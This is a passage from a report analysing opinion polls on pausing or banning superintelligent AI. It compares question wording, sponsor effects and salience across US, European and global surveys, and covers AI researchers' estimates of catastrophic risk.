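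The complaint was about as common seven months earlier. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 per cent for February, so the summer's news about runaway AI agents did not noticeably increase the share who thought AI was moving too fast. The comparison is rough because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in the later poll picked one of the three speeds.

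### Competition with China

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that China would overtake the United States. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* recounts that Brad Smith of Microsoft made this argument in 2023. President Trump gave the same reason for resisting a slowdown in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Several pollsters have therefore asked Americans to weigh caution against speed, but not all of them mentioned a foreign rival.

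The main question in Gallup's 2025 survey did not mention a ban. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which the reason given for speed was to stay ahead of "countries like China".

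| Poll | Cautious option | Fast option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review advanced models more actively before release | Avoid new reviews and help US companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% |
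| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Make sure AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |

Support for developing AI quickly was about twice as high in the three polls that mentioned foreign competition as in Gallup's, which suggests that some people accept more risk when there is a rival. But part of the difference must come from how the questions were designed. Gallup's fast option required people to give up existing rules, and 11 per cent of its respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos polls stated a preference.

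Two neighbouring questions in the AI Policy Institute's survey offered a safety review of advanced models as the cautious option. In one, the argument for speed was the need to "stay ahead of foreign competitors", and in the other it was a warning that red tape could slow American innovation. Respondents preferred the safety review by 69 per cent to 19 in the first and 68 to 20 in the second. The descriptions of the options also differed, so this is not a clean experiment, but foreign competition seems to have been no more persuasive than red tape.

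Most Americans also want the United States to lead in AI. In Gallup's survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than others, so at least 59 per cent wanted both that lead and the safety rules. Respondents to the CBS News poll wanted a slowdown but thought the United States should develop AI faster than China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China, which suggests that control matters more to people, as the Los Angeles Times reports.

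Fear of foreign rivals can also increase support for restrictions. Seventy-one per cent of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute thought it more important to keep powerful AI away from America's enemies and preserve the country's strategic advantage than to give developers freedom to innovate, while 17 per cent put developers' freedom first. Sixty-four per cent supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Support for those limits was higher among Republicans (72 per cent) than Democrats (61 per cent).

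Voters did not have to choose between a ban and losing the AI race in any of these questions. Every cautious option in the table lets American companies keep developing AI, so people could pick one and still expect the United States to stay ahead. A ban on superintelligence in the United States alone would be a harder choice, because China might then build it first. Many people want an American lead, so support for a ban would probably fall if pollsters stated that risk.

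An international ban would reduce the risk, but voters would have to trust other governments. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards with other countries and included the objection that "adversaries like China" would carry on without restrictions. Fifty-five per cent of voters were in favour, including 49 per cent of Republicans, and 26 per cent were against. In a question that mentioned no other country, 62 per cent of voters and 61 per cent of Republicans had preferred government-led standards to company-led ones. The mention of China may not be the only cause of the lower figures, because the question about shared standards also included a warning that foreign governments could gain influence over US companies.

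Republicans' willingness to cooperate depends on the partner. In a May poll (Fox News, 2026), six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently, while six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. But when Gallup offered Republicans a choice of partners for developing AI, only 19 per cent preferred to work alone, and more chose to work with allies. A ban on superintelligence would also need China's agreement, which is harder to win support for than a partnership with allies. However, majorities of both parties favoured an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons in the survey by the Program for Public Consultation.

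## How firm are these opinions?

Poll wording and method can shift measured support for restraining AI by about ten points, and sometimes more. That can turn a majority into a minority, but it doesn't close the gap between supporters and opponents of a pause or a conditional ban, which is usually more than 20 points. Most people still favour strict rules for AI after reading the case against them. There is much less evidence that they care enough to vote on the issue.

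### Agreeing out of habit

Survey researchers call the tendency to agree with any statement acquiescence bias. One possible reason for it is that disagreeing feels impolite. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on whether chatbots show the same bias, cites a 1999 estimate by the psychologist Jon Krosnick that the effect is around 10 per cent. The estimate is not specific to surveys about AI. If it applied in full to *AI Principles*, in which 69 per cent of likely voters agreed with a conditional ban, real support would be about 59 per cent.

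One-sided statements can also misrepresent the public mood. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll included in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), 66 per cent agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76 per cent agreed that people need to keep up with it. A person can believe both, but quoting only one figure could make the public sound either alarmed or eager.

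But people also reject statements they dislike. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) put opposing statements to 2,519 adults in October 2025. Just over a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the benefits, and half disagreed. Thirty-six per cent agreed that, given the benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. If a habit of agreeing with statements produced most of the agreement in AI polls, far more people would have agreed that creating AI is wrong. The habit can explain only a small part of the 69 per cent.

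### Answers made up on the spot

Many people have never thought about banning superintelligence until a pollster asks. They tend to answer anyway, and researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that in many surveys, researchers assume respondents are familiar with AI and never check. A pseudo-opinion may still reflect a real attitude, such as a general preference for caution, but it can easily change with the wording of the question.

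Early in a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens in April 2023, 43 per cent said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. When YouGov later named possible causes, 66 per cent were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it, and 46 per cent were concerned that AI would. Anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons should also be concerned about extinction, so at least 23 per cent of respondents contradicted themselves. YouGov concluded that naming a cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. Polls on superintelligence name several causes, so the share of people who call extinction a good reason to stop is probably higher than the share who had it in mind beforehand.

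The order of the questions mattered less. In an earlier poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov asked about extinction by AI straight after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected, so in the new survey YouGov moved that question later and listed AI among eight other threats. The share concerned about AI was 46 per cent both times.

### Descriptions that mention danger

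Pollsters often describe advanced AI before asking about it, sometimes in alarming terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how frightening material affects opinion by questioning 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't. For safety testing, the ratio was 37. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not how large the change was. The results were inconclusive on whether views about humans losing control of AI changed.

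The experiment is a limited guide to polls. Every reader in this group saw the alarming articles, so there is no comparison group to show how much views would have changed anyway. The articles were also much longer than a pollster's description, and Hou and colleagues did not ask about a pause or a ban. Another 718 people read neutral articles, some of which used human terms for AI, such as "how they think". These terms, a suspected source of bias, made little or no difference to opinions.

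YouGov's April 2023 survey tested this more directly by dividing respondents at random into three groups and asking each about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 per cent when the question gave no arguments, 61 per cent when it cited the fears of the technology leaders who had called for a pause, and 60 per cent when it also included their critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But each group contained only about 330 people, so the difference between any two has a margin of error of about seven points. Mentioning the fears could have had no effect or raised support by ten points.

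### Sponsors who choose the words

Organisations that want to restrain AI have paid for many of the polls on superintelligence. These include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the AI Policy Institute, which the research group AI Impacts describes as "a pro-caution advocacy organization". A sponsor chooses the questions, their wording and order, and which results to publish. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, lists polls by other people and can leave out any of the dozens available that don't support its case.

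Several pollsters soon asked about the six-month pause proposed in the open letter of March 2023, so their results can be compared to see how much wording matters. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) describes the most careful of these surveys, run by Rethink Priorities. On 14 April 2023 they recruited 2,523 people from Prolific, an online pool of paid volunteers. The invitation mentioned only "current attitudes", so that people with strong feelings about AI would not be more likely to join. They kept the 2,444 who completed the survey and passed attention checks.

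Elsey and Moss then adjusted their results because Prolific's members are not typical Americans. They used a statistical model to estimate how answers varied with age, education, income, party and other traits, and weighted its predictions by how common each combination of traits is in the population. They also used a milder question than YouGov, which had told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders signed the letter. They wrote only that "some" had, and they included the view of leaders who disagreed. They estimated that 51 per cent of adults supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it, 20 per cent were neutral and 4 per cent didn't know.

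| Poll in 2023 | What it asked about | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | Six-month pause, with the signatories' fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same question | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The same, with the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, second poll | Six-month pause, with no arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Elsey and Moss | Pause, with both views and fewer signatories implied | 51% | 25% |
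| AI Policy Institute and YouGov | "Legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Support was lowest in the poll for the AI Policy Institute, the sponsor most openly in favour of caution. This is probably because its question mentioned legal enforcement, which people could oppose even if they wanted companies to pause voluntarily. A sponsor's aims are therefore a poor guide to a poll's results. YouGov's two polls used identical wording, but their results differed by eight points. The first took place just after the letter appeared and included different other questions, so timing and context can matter as much as wording.

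Supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one even in the least favourable poll. Answers to general questions about AI are much less stable. In January 2023 Monmouth University found that 9 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41 per cent expected more harm. Three months later Elsey and Moss found that 48 per cent expected more good and 31 per cent expected more harm. They suspect that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" frightened people. The experiment by Hou and colleagues casts some doubt on that explanation, and the two polls also offered different answer options. Either way, a question about a specific policy is a better guide to what people want than a question about their general feelings.

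### People who volunteer for surveys

A poll of volunteers can be wrong by more than its stated margin of error, and no formula can calculate how much more. Most opinion research on AI has this problem or a worse one. Of 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues examined, 18 per cent used random samples, 39 per cent used quotas or weights to make an online sample more representative, and 43 per cent did neither.

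Comparing two polls gives some idea of how large the error could be. In early 2023, Monmouth and Rethink Priorities both asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Monmouth found 55 per cent in favour, and Rethink Priorities (Elsey and Moss) found 70 per cent. Some of that 15-point gap may be a real change in opinion over the three months between the polls, when AI was often in the news. But the rest must come from differences in sampling and method, so readers who rely on a stated margin of three points will be too confident.

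The error doesn't necessarily exaggerate worry about AI. Elsey and Moss found that infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI than frequent users, so an online panel may slightly understate concern. Polls that recruit people at random also show concern, as the opt-in polls do. Almost two-thirds of the AP-NORC panel, for example, thought AI was developing too quickly.

### Pollsters with different aims

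Neutral pollsters also find demand for restraint, which suggests that sponsors' wording did not produce it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Sixty-five per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Public Citizen's list also includes a poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that promotes innovation, in which only 21 per cent supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons.

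Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that leaves people little room to simply agree with whatever a survey proposes. Respondents read a balanced summary of AI's benefits and risks, then saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Each proposal combined a goal (innovation or safety), a regulator (government or technology firms) and a level (national or international). Because the combinations varied at random, if people chose proposals with one feature more often, that feature must have been the reason.

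In an experiment across seven countries, people chose proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation. The United States was among the countries where this preference was strongest. American voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by a much wider margin, 78 to 8. The margins differ partly because every proposal in the experiment involved some regulation, and the proposals' other features also affected people's choices. Even so, the preference for safety looks more moderate when people have to weigh it against other things.

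These pollsters all found that Americans want more regulation and more caution. None of them asked about a ban on superintelligence, so their findings make the polls on a ban more believable but cannot confirm how many people support one.

### Decisions after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to find out what people think once they are informed. As the Program for Public Consultation's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* explains, respondents go through the steps that a legislator would:

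1. They read a short briefing on the issue and the proposal.
2. They judge arguments for and against it.
3. They recommend what their elected representatives should do.

Experts from each side review the text beforehand to check that the briefing is accurate and the arguments are the strongest available. This addresses two of the main weaknesses of ordinary polls, because respondents learn about the subject before they answer and neither side controls the wording.

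In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), one proposal would require AI that makes important decisions, for example about health care or hiring, to pass a government test before use. Between 59 and 69 per cent of respondents found each argument against it convincing, including the claim that companies can deal with risks faster than the government. Between 77 and 84 per cent found each argument in favour convincing. After considering the arguments, 79 per cent supported the proposal.

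The item most relevant to superintelligence was a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control. Opponents argued that such weapons might reduce civilian casualties, and that a country which gave them up could hand an advantage to its enemies. Between 60 and 64 per cent of respondents found each argument against the treaty convincing. Between 74 and 81 per cent found each argument in favour convincing, such as the risk of the weapons getting out of control. In the end, 74 per cent supported the treaty, with an international agency to enforce it. For each opposing argument, at least a third of respondents must have found it convincing and still supported the treaty.

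The objection that rivals would gain an advantage is also central to the case against banning superintelligence, and the result shows that people can take it seriously and still want a ban. But autonomous weapons are easier to give up, because most people see little benefit in them, whereas superintelligence might cure diseases. The Program for Public Consultation's closest question on general AI was about a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, not forbid it. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of 2,509 adults favoured such a treaty in February 2026, and 79 per cent favoured a weapons treaty in a question with slightly different wording.

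The method also has weaknesses. The programme recruits from opt-in panels, and its response rate in 2025 was 7.9 per cent. Because everyone reads the briefing, the results do not show how many people it persuaded. Respondents work through the material quickly and alone, whereas members of the public in a citizens' assembly or deliberative poll discuss an issue together and can question experts. A ban on superintelligence would suit that format well, because people would have time to consider how to enforce it, what China would do and which benefits they might lose.

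### How much the issue matters to voters

A person can support a ban but rarely think about it. Questions about policy do not measure salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. The Rethink Priorities survey is unusual because it covered both support and salience. Although 51 per cent supported a pause, 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. When Elsey and Moss asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid impact.

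Those figures are from 2023, and interest has grown since then. By September 2026 most Americans had followed the news about AI companies' own calls for a slowdown, but that doesn't show that AI would affect their votes. To measure how much the issue matters to voters, a pollster has to ask them to name the country's most important problem, as Gallup does, or to choose between AI and issues such as prices, health care and immigration. The 2026 results on a conditional ban and on the Sanders–Casar package include no such comparison, so AI's rank among voters' concerns remains uncertain.

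Some poll questions don't measure salience, though they seem to. According to Public Citizen, 76 per cent of voters told the AI Policy Institute in January 2024 that they would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI. The question mentioned no other issue. In a real election, the same voters could easily choose the other candidate because of taxes or abortion.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters who divide as respondents did in *AI Principles*, with 69,000 in favour of a conditional ban and 9,000 against. Suppose also that 1 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of the opponents would change their vote over the issue. A politician would then lose 690 votes by opposing the ban and 900 by supporting it, so opposing it would be safer even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than seven to one. Companies can also lobby and donate between elections, when few voters are following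 a bill. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people's attitudes to AI do not show how they will behave politically.

Low salience also makes a weaker law more likely. When they had to choose, most voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful AI, and people who rarely think about the issue are unlikely to punish a politician for choosing standards.

People can quickly come to care more about an issue, though. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where dramatic events have shifted public views on regulation. A serious AI accident could lead many passive supporters of a ban to base their vote on it. An advertising campaign about lost cures or Chinese dominance might turn some of the same people against a ban.

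## Does support hold outside the United States?

People in Canada and Western Europe are about as willing to pause AI as Americans are. A September 2026 poll in six countries found that 45 to 51 per cent of adults favoured a pause, while 31 to 40 per cent wanted development to continue. In Britain, 60 per cent have backed a ban on AI smarter than humans. There is much less evidence from the rest of the world. The large surveys that include India, Indonesia or Nigeria cover general hopes and worries about AI, and their reported results include nothing about a ban.

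### Why other countries matter

A government that bans superintelligence on its own stops only its own companies, so Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote their version of the prohibition as a treaty. Opponents use the same fact against national bans. The technology site BGR called a British ban "a futile endeavor", arguing that the rest of the world would build superintelligence anyway. Some supporters still think prohibition is in their country's interest. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, a former UK Defence Secretary argues that Britain's sovereignty over AI depends on prohibition.

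A treaty would need the United States and China above all, since their companies lead the field. It would also need enough other governments to keep AI development from moving elsewhere. Public support in those countries would make it easier for their leaders to sign.

### The six-country poll

The London firm Public First ran the poll online for the news outlet POLITICO from 13 to 15 September 2026, with more than 2,000 adults in each country. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), people could say that AI is "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

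The table combines the American figures with the French ones from Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (2026) and the British and German ones from Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Where the table gives a range, the country's figure lies within it.

| Country | Pause | Continue | See at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity |
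|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 51% | 31–40% | Nearly two-thirds |
| United States | 48% | 31% | About 63% |
| France | 48% | 33% | 62% |
| Canada | 45–51% | 31–40% | Nearly two-thirds |
| Spain | 45–51% | 31–40% | Over half |
| Germany | 45% | 31–40% | Over half |

In all six countries, more people chose the pause than chose to continue, but they were rarely a majority. The highest figure was 50.8 per cent before rounding, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax, and the margin of error was 2.2 points. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek account of the same poll, calls the support for a pause a plurality, which is more accurate than Digi24's "majority". Britain's lead over Germany is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over France and the United States could be.

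The American result is well below the 64 and 67 per cent who supported a pause in two polls from 2025. Those pollsters asked people to judge a pause on its own, whereas Public First also gave them a reason to continue. In addition, Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) records that 22 per cent of Americans said they didn't know. Among Americans who picked a side, 61 per cent chose the pause, compared with 59 per cent in France.

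The choice was about advanced AI in general, not just superintelligence. The two options, as reported, did not specify how long a pause would last, whether a law would impose it or whether other countries would pause too. Respondents also could not choose safety rules instead. Given a choice between mandatory standards and a temporary ban, most American voters preferred the standards, and many of the Europeans who chose a pause might have done the same.

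### How many people fear extinction

Across the six countries, an average of 12 per cent thought that advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with 17 per cent in the United States. An average of 26 per cent called the risk moderate, and between 22 and 33 per cent saw a very low risk or none. In France, only 6 per cent ruled out any risk.

"Moderate" has no fixed meaning here. One person might use it for a chance of one in a hundred and another for one in three. The answers are therefore a poor guide to how likely people think extinction is, but they do show that most people in these countries don't dismiss the possibility.

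Many people who saw a risk still did not choose a pause. In the United States, about 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk and 48 per cent chose the pause, so at least 15 per cent were in this group. Some of them may doubt that a pause would work, or expect that other countries would not pause.

Some AI company employees say that the technology could kill everyone. In all six countries, respondents were more likely to think these warnings were sincere than to see them as marketing. In France, 49 per cent thought the warnings were sincere and 25 per cent suspected they were marketing, though suspicion rose to 34 per cent among people aged 25 to 34.

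### Party differences in the United States and France

Americans who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 chose the pause by 58 per cent to 28. Donald Trump's voters chose it by 44 to 40, a lead too small to be sure of in a subgroup. The two groups were closer on the danger, with 70 per cent of Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk, and 17 per cent of each thinking destruction almost certain. Trump called the extinction risk a hoax on 14 September, halfway through the polling, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view.

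Thirteen per cent of Harris voters and 16 per cent of Trump voters didn't know whether they wanted a pause. Both figures are below the national 22 per cent, so people who voted for neither candidate must have been much more likely to be undecided.

French voters were less divided by party. Support for a pause was 56 per cent among those who intended to vote for the left-wing Nouveau Front populaire, 51 per cent for the centrist Ensemble and 48 per cent for the far-right Rassemblement national. People aged 18 to 24 were the most supportive of any age group, at 55 per cent.

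Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, called the poll's results a classic technology panic, in which people have heard frightening stories but haven't yet felt the benefits. He expects their fear to ease as they gain experience, and pointed out that at least a third of adults in every country polled except Spain rarely or never use AI. The Spanish results partly support him, because people there use AI more and fear extinction less. The young French adults are harder to explain this way, because they want a pause more than any other age group does, even though fewer than 5 per cent of them never use AI, against 22 per cent of the whole French sample.

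Chilson's argument about timing is stronger. An Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest on 8 September, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown just before the poll began. Public First would need to repeat the question in a quieter month to find out how much of the support lasts.

### Whether people would accept falling behind

A country gives up little in a pause if its companies are not in the lead. The European Union has almost no developers of the most advanced models, and its strongest candidate is the French company Mistral. A German or Spaniard who supports a pause is mostly asking American and Chinese companies to stop. Mistral rejects a pause and accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of using recent safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, has supported a slowdown,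 although the EU spent most of the past year trying to catch up.

Public First asked people whether they would let their own country fall behind if its AI were safer and more responsible as a result. About 53 per cent of Britons and Canadians would. In France, 43 per cent were willing and 40 per cent were unwilling, and men were far more likely than women to be unwilling (50 per cent to 31). Almost half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

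These answers concern restraint by one country. Under a treaty that every leading country obeyed, no country would have to fall behind, so some who refused might accept a joint pause. Others would still refuse because they expect rivals to cheat. The poll can't separate the two groups, and the difference matters to anyone who wants an international ban.

### British polls on superintelligence

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, commissioned most of the British polling on superintelligence from YouGov. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports a survey from 18 and 19 October in which 60 per cent believed that public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, and 78 per cent supported a global watchdog for AI development. A month earlier, YouGov had asked American voters a very similar question for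 the AI Policy Institute, and 63 per cent wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. These are the most closely matched questions from the two countries, and the results are almost the same. Both sponsors favour restraint, so the comparison is better evidence that Britons and Americans agree than of how many would support a ban.

Later results depend on the measure:

| Measure put to the British public | Support | Reported by |
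|---|---|---|
| A law requiring developers to prove that AI is safe before release | 87% | BGR |
| The government's AI safety institute as a regulator | 74% | ControlAI |
| "Halting the quick development of superintelligence" | 73% | ControlAI |
| A licensing regime | 71% | ControlAI |
| A ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 60% | BGR |

The phrase about "quick development" is ControlAI's own summary in its *2025 Poll Results* (2025), and it is ambiguous because a person could agree with it and want superintelligence developed slowly rather than banned. The 60 per cent support for a ban is therefore the safer figure to quote. It is 27 points below support for requiring proof of safety before release, so Britons, like Americans, favour safety requirements more than a ban. None of these questions covered the text of the UK bill of September 2026.

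In an earlier UK survey, Public First found that only 21 per cent of respondents thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea. The other 79 per cent can't all be counted as opponents, since some will have had no view. Forty per cent said they hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying to create one, which suggests that much of the British public has had little time to think about the issue.

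### Rules in continental Europe

In continental Europe, the clearest results concern regulation. YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* covers France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain in 2025. In each country, between 55 and 73 per cent thought governments should give effective regulation a higher priority than encouraging development. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* interprets a separate nine-country survey as "demand for rules, not bans". That may well be right, but people who want rules can also support a ban on one kind of AI, and Americans have backed both when pollsters asked about them separately.

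YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States tend to be more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The POLITICO poll fits this pattern only partly. Britain ranked above Germany, but the French were as ready to pause as the Americans.

### India, China and the more optimistic countries

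Sentiment toward AI is more positive outside the United States. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

The Pew Research Center got a gloomier result when it surveyed 25 countries, including India and Indonesia, in early 2025. Its report, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), covers awareness of AI, concern or excitement about its use, and trust in different governments to regulate it. New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, 16 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 42 per cent felt both equally. The more excited group was not the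 largest in any country. The two surveys covered different countries, but the large share with mixed feelings probably explains some of the contrast, because someone who is equally hopeful and worried might call their feelings positive if they had to choose.

Two other surveys include countries outside the West. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Ranking AI against other issues better indicates how much it matters to people than a question about AI alone, but people can be concerned about AI without wanting to prohibit it. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults in India for a 21-country survey in autumn 2025. Google paid for the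 survey, and the interviews were online, so they excluded Indians without internet access.

None of the reported results from these four surveys is comparable with American and British polling on banning superintelligence. The optimism they found does not necessarily mean opposition to a ban. Gallup's respondents were thinking about their daily lives, and a farmer in India who values AI for weather forecasts has no obvious reason to want a machine that outperforms all humans. But people who have seen mostly benefits from AI may be reluctant to forbid any of it. Restraint may also be less popular outside the United States, which was among the countries with the strongest preference for safety over innovation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment. Dreksler and colleagues, whose review draws mainly on North America and Europe, warn against applying its findings to other regions.

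China is the most serious gap in the polling, because no treaty would work without it. Public First left China out of its 15-country survey, and Pew asked whether people trusted China to regulate AI, so neither survey shows whether Chinese citizens would accept a ban. Their opinion would also matter less than in a democracy, because China's leaders do not face competitive elections and could sign or refuse a treaty whatever the public thought.

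## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Many AI researchers take the risk of catastrophe seriously, but there is no sign that most want to halt advanced AI. In the latest large survey, about half put the chance of human extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human power, at 10 per cent or more, but as many wanted AI to progress faster as wanted it to slow down. In a survey for a leading scientific society, about 70 per cent opposed halting research on AGI until people can fully control such systems. Nobody appears to have surveyed researchers on whether the law should prohibit superintelligence.

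### How likely researchers think catastrophe is

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It invites people who have published at the leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The first survey had 352 respondents. The third, conducted in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778. Its main question on risk was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 5 per cent.

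AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 under the headline *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 replies, and reached the figure of 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question on risk was now 10 per cent.

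| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median risk of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean risk | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share who put the risk at 10% or more | 38–51%, depending on the question | 51%, three questions combined |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

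The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 once just over half of them say 10 or higher, as 51 per cent did in 2024. Researchers may have become somewhat more worried, but the doubling makes the change look much bigger than it was. The mean is higher than the median in both years because a minority gave very high estimates. In 2024, 26 per cent put the risk at 25 per cent or more.

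Advocates often simplify the result. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who helped write the treaty proposal, described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). But the question also covered futures in which people survive and permanently lose power, so a researcher could answer 10 per cent and think extinction much less likely.

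Researchers' answers also depend on how AI Impacts words the question. In 2023 it asked some of them about catastrophe from "human inability to control" advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The general question, which covers every way AI could cause the same outcome, had a median of 5 per cent. One cause cannot be more likely than all causes combined, so these answers are not precise calculations. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the finding is robust because the median was at least 5 per cent in all four versions of the question. That supports the claim that researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show whether 5 or 10 per cent is the better estimate.

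Another 10 per cent estimate is for catastrophic harm from AI within five years without further safeguards. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, it comes from a study of more than 270 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses, so a market crash could qualify without killing anyone.

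Most researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought that false information made with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. When University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about their concerns, 3 per cent put existential risk first. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, as Portfolio points out, because a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about everyday problems. But researchers' main worries affect what policy they want. Existing models can already produce convincing fakes, so a ban on superintelligence would do little to address the concerns of a researcher who mainly fears deception.

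### What policy researchers favour

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked the survey question closest to the Statement's demand. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025, its president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 researchers on the future of the field, which also surveyed 475 people. The Decoder reports that 67 per cent of them were from universities and 53 per cent from North America. About 70 per cent of respondents opposed the idea of halting research aimed at AGI until there is a way to fully control it.

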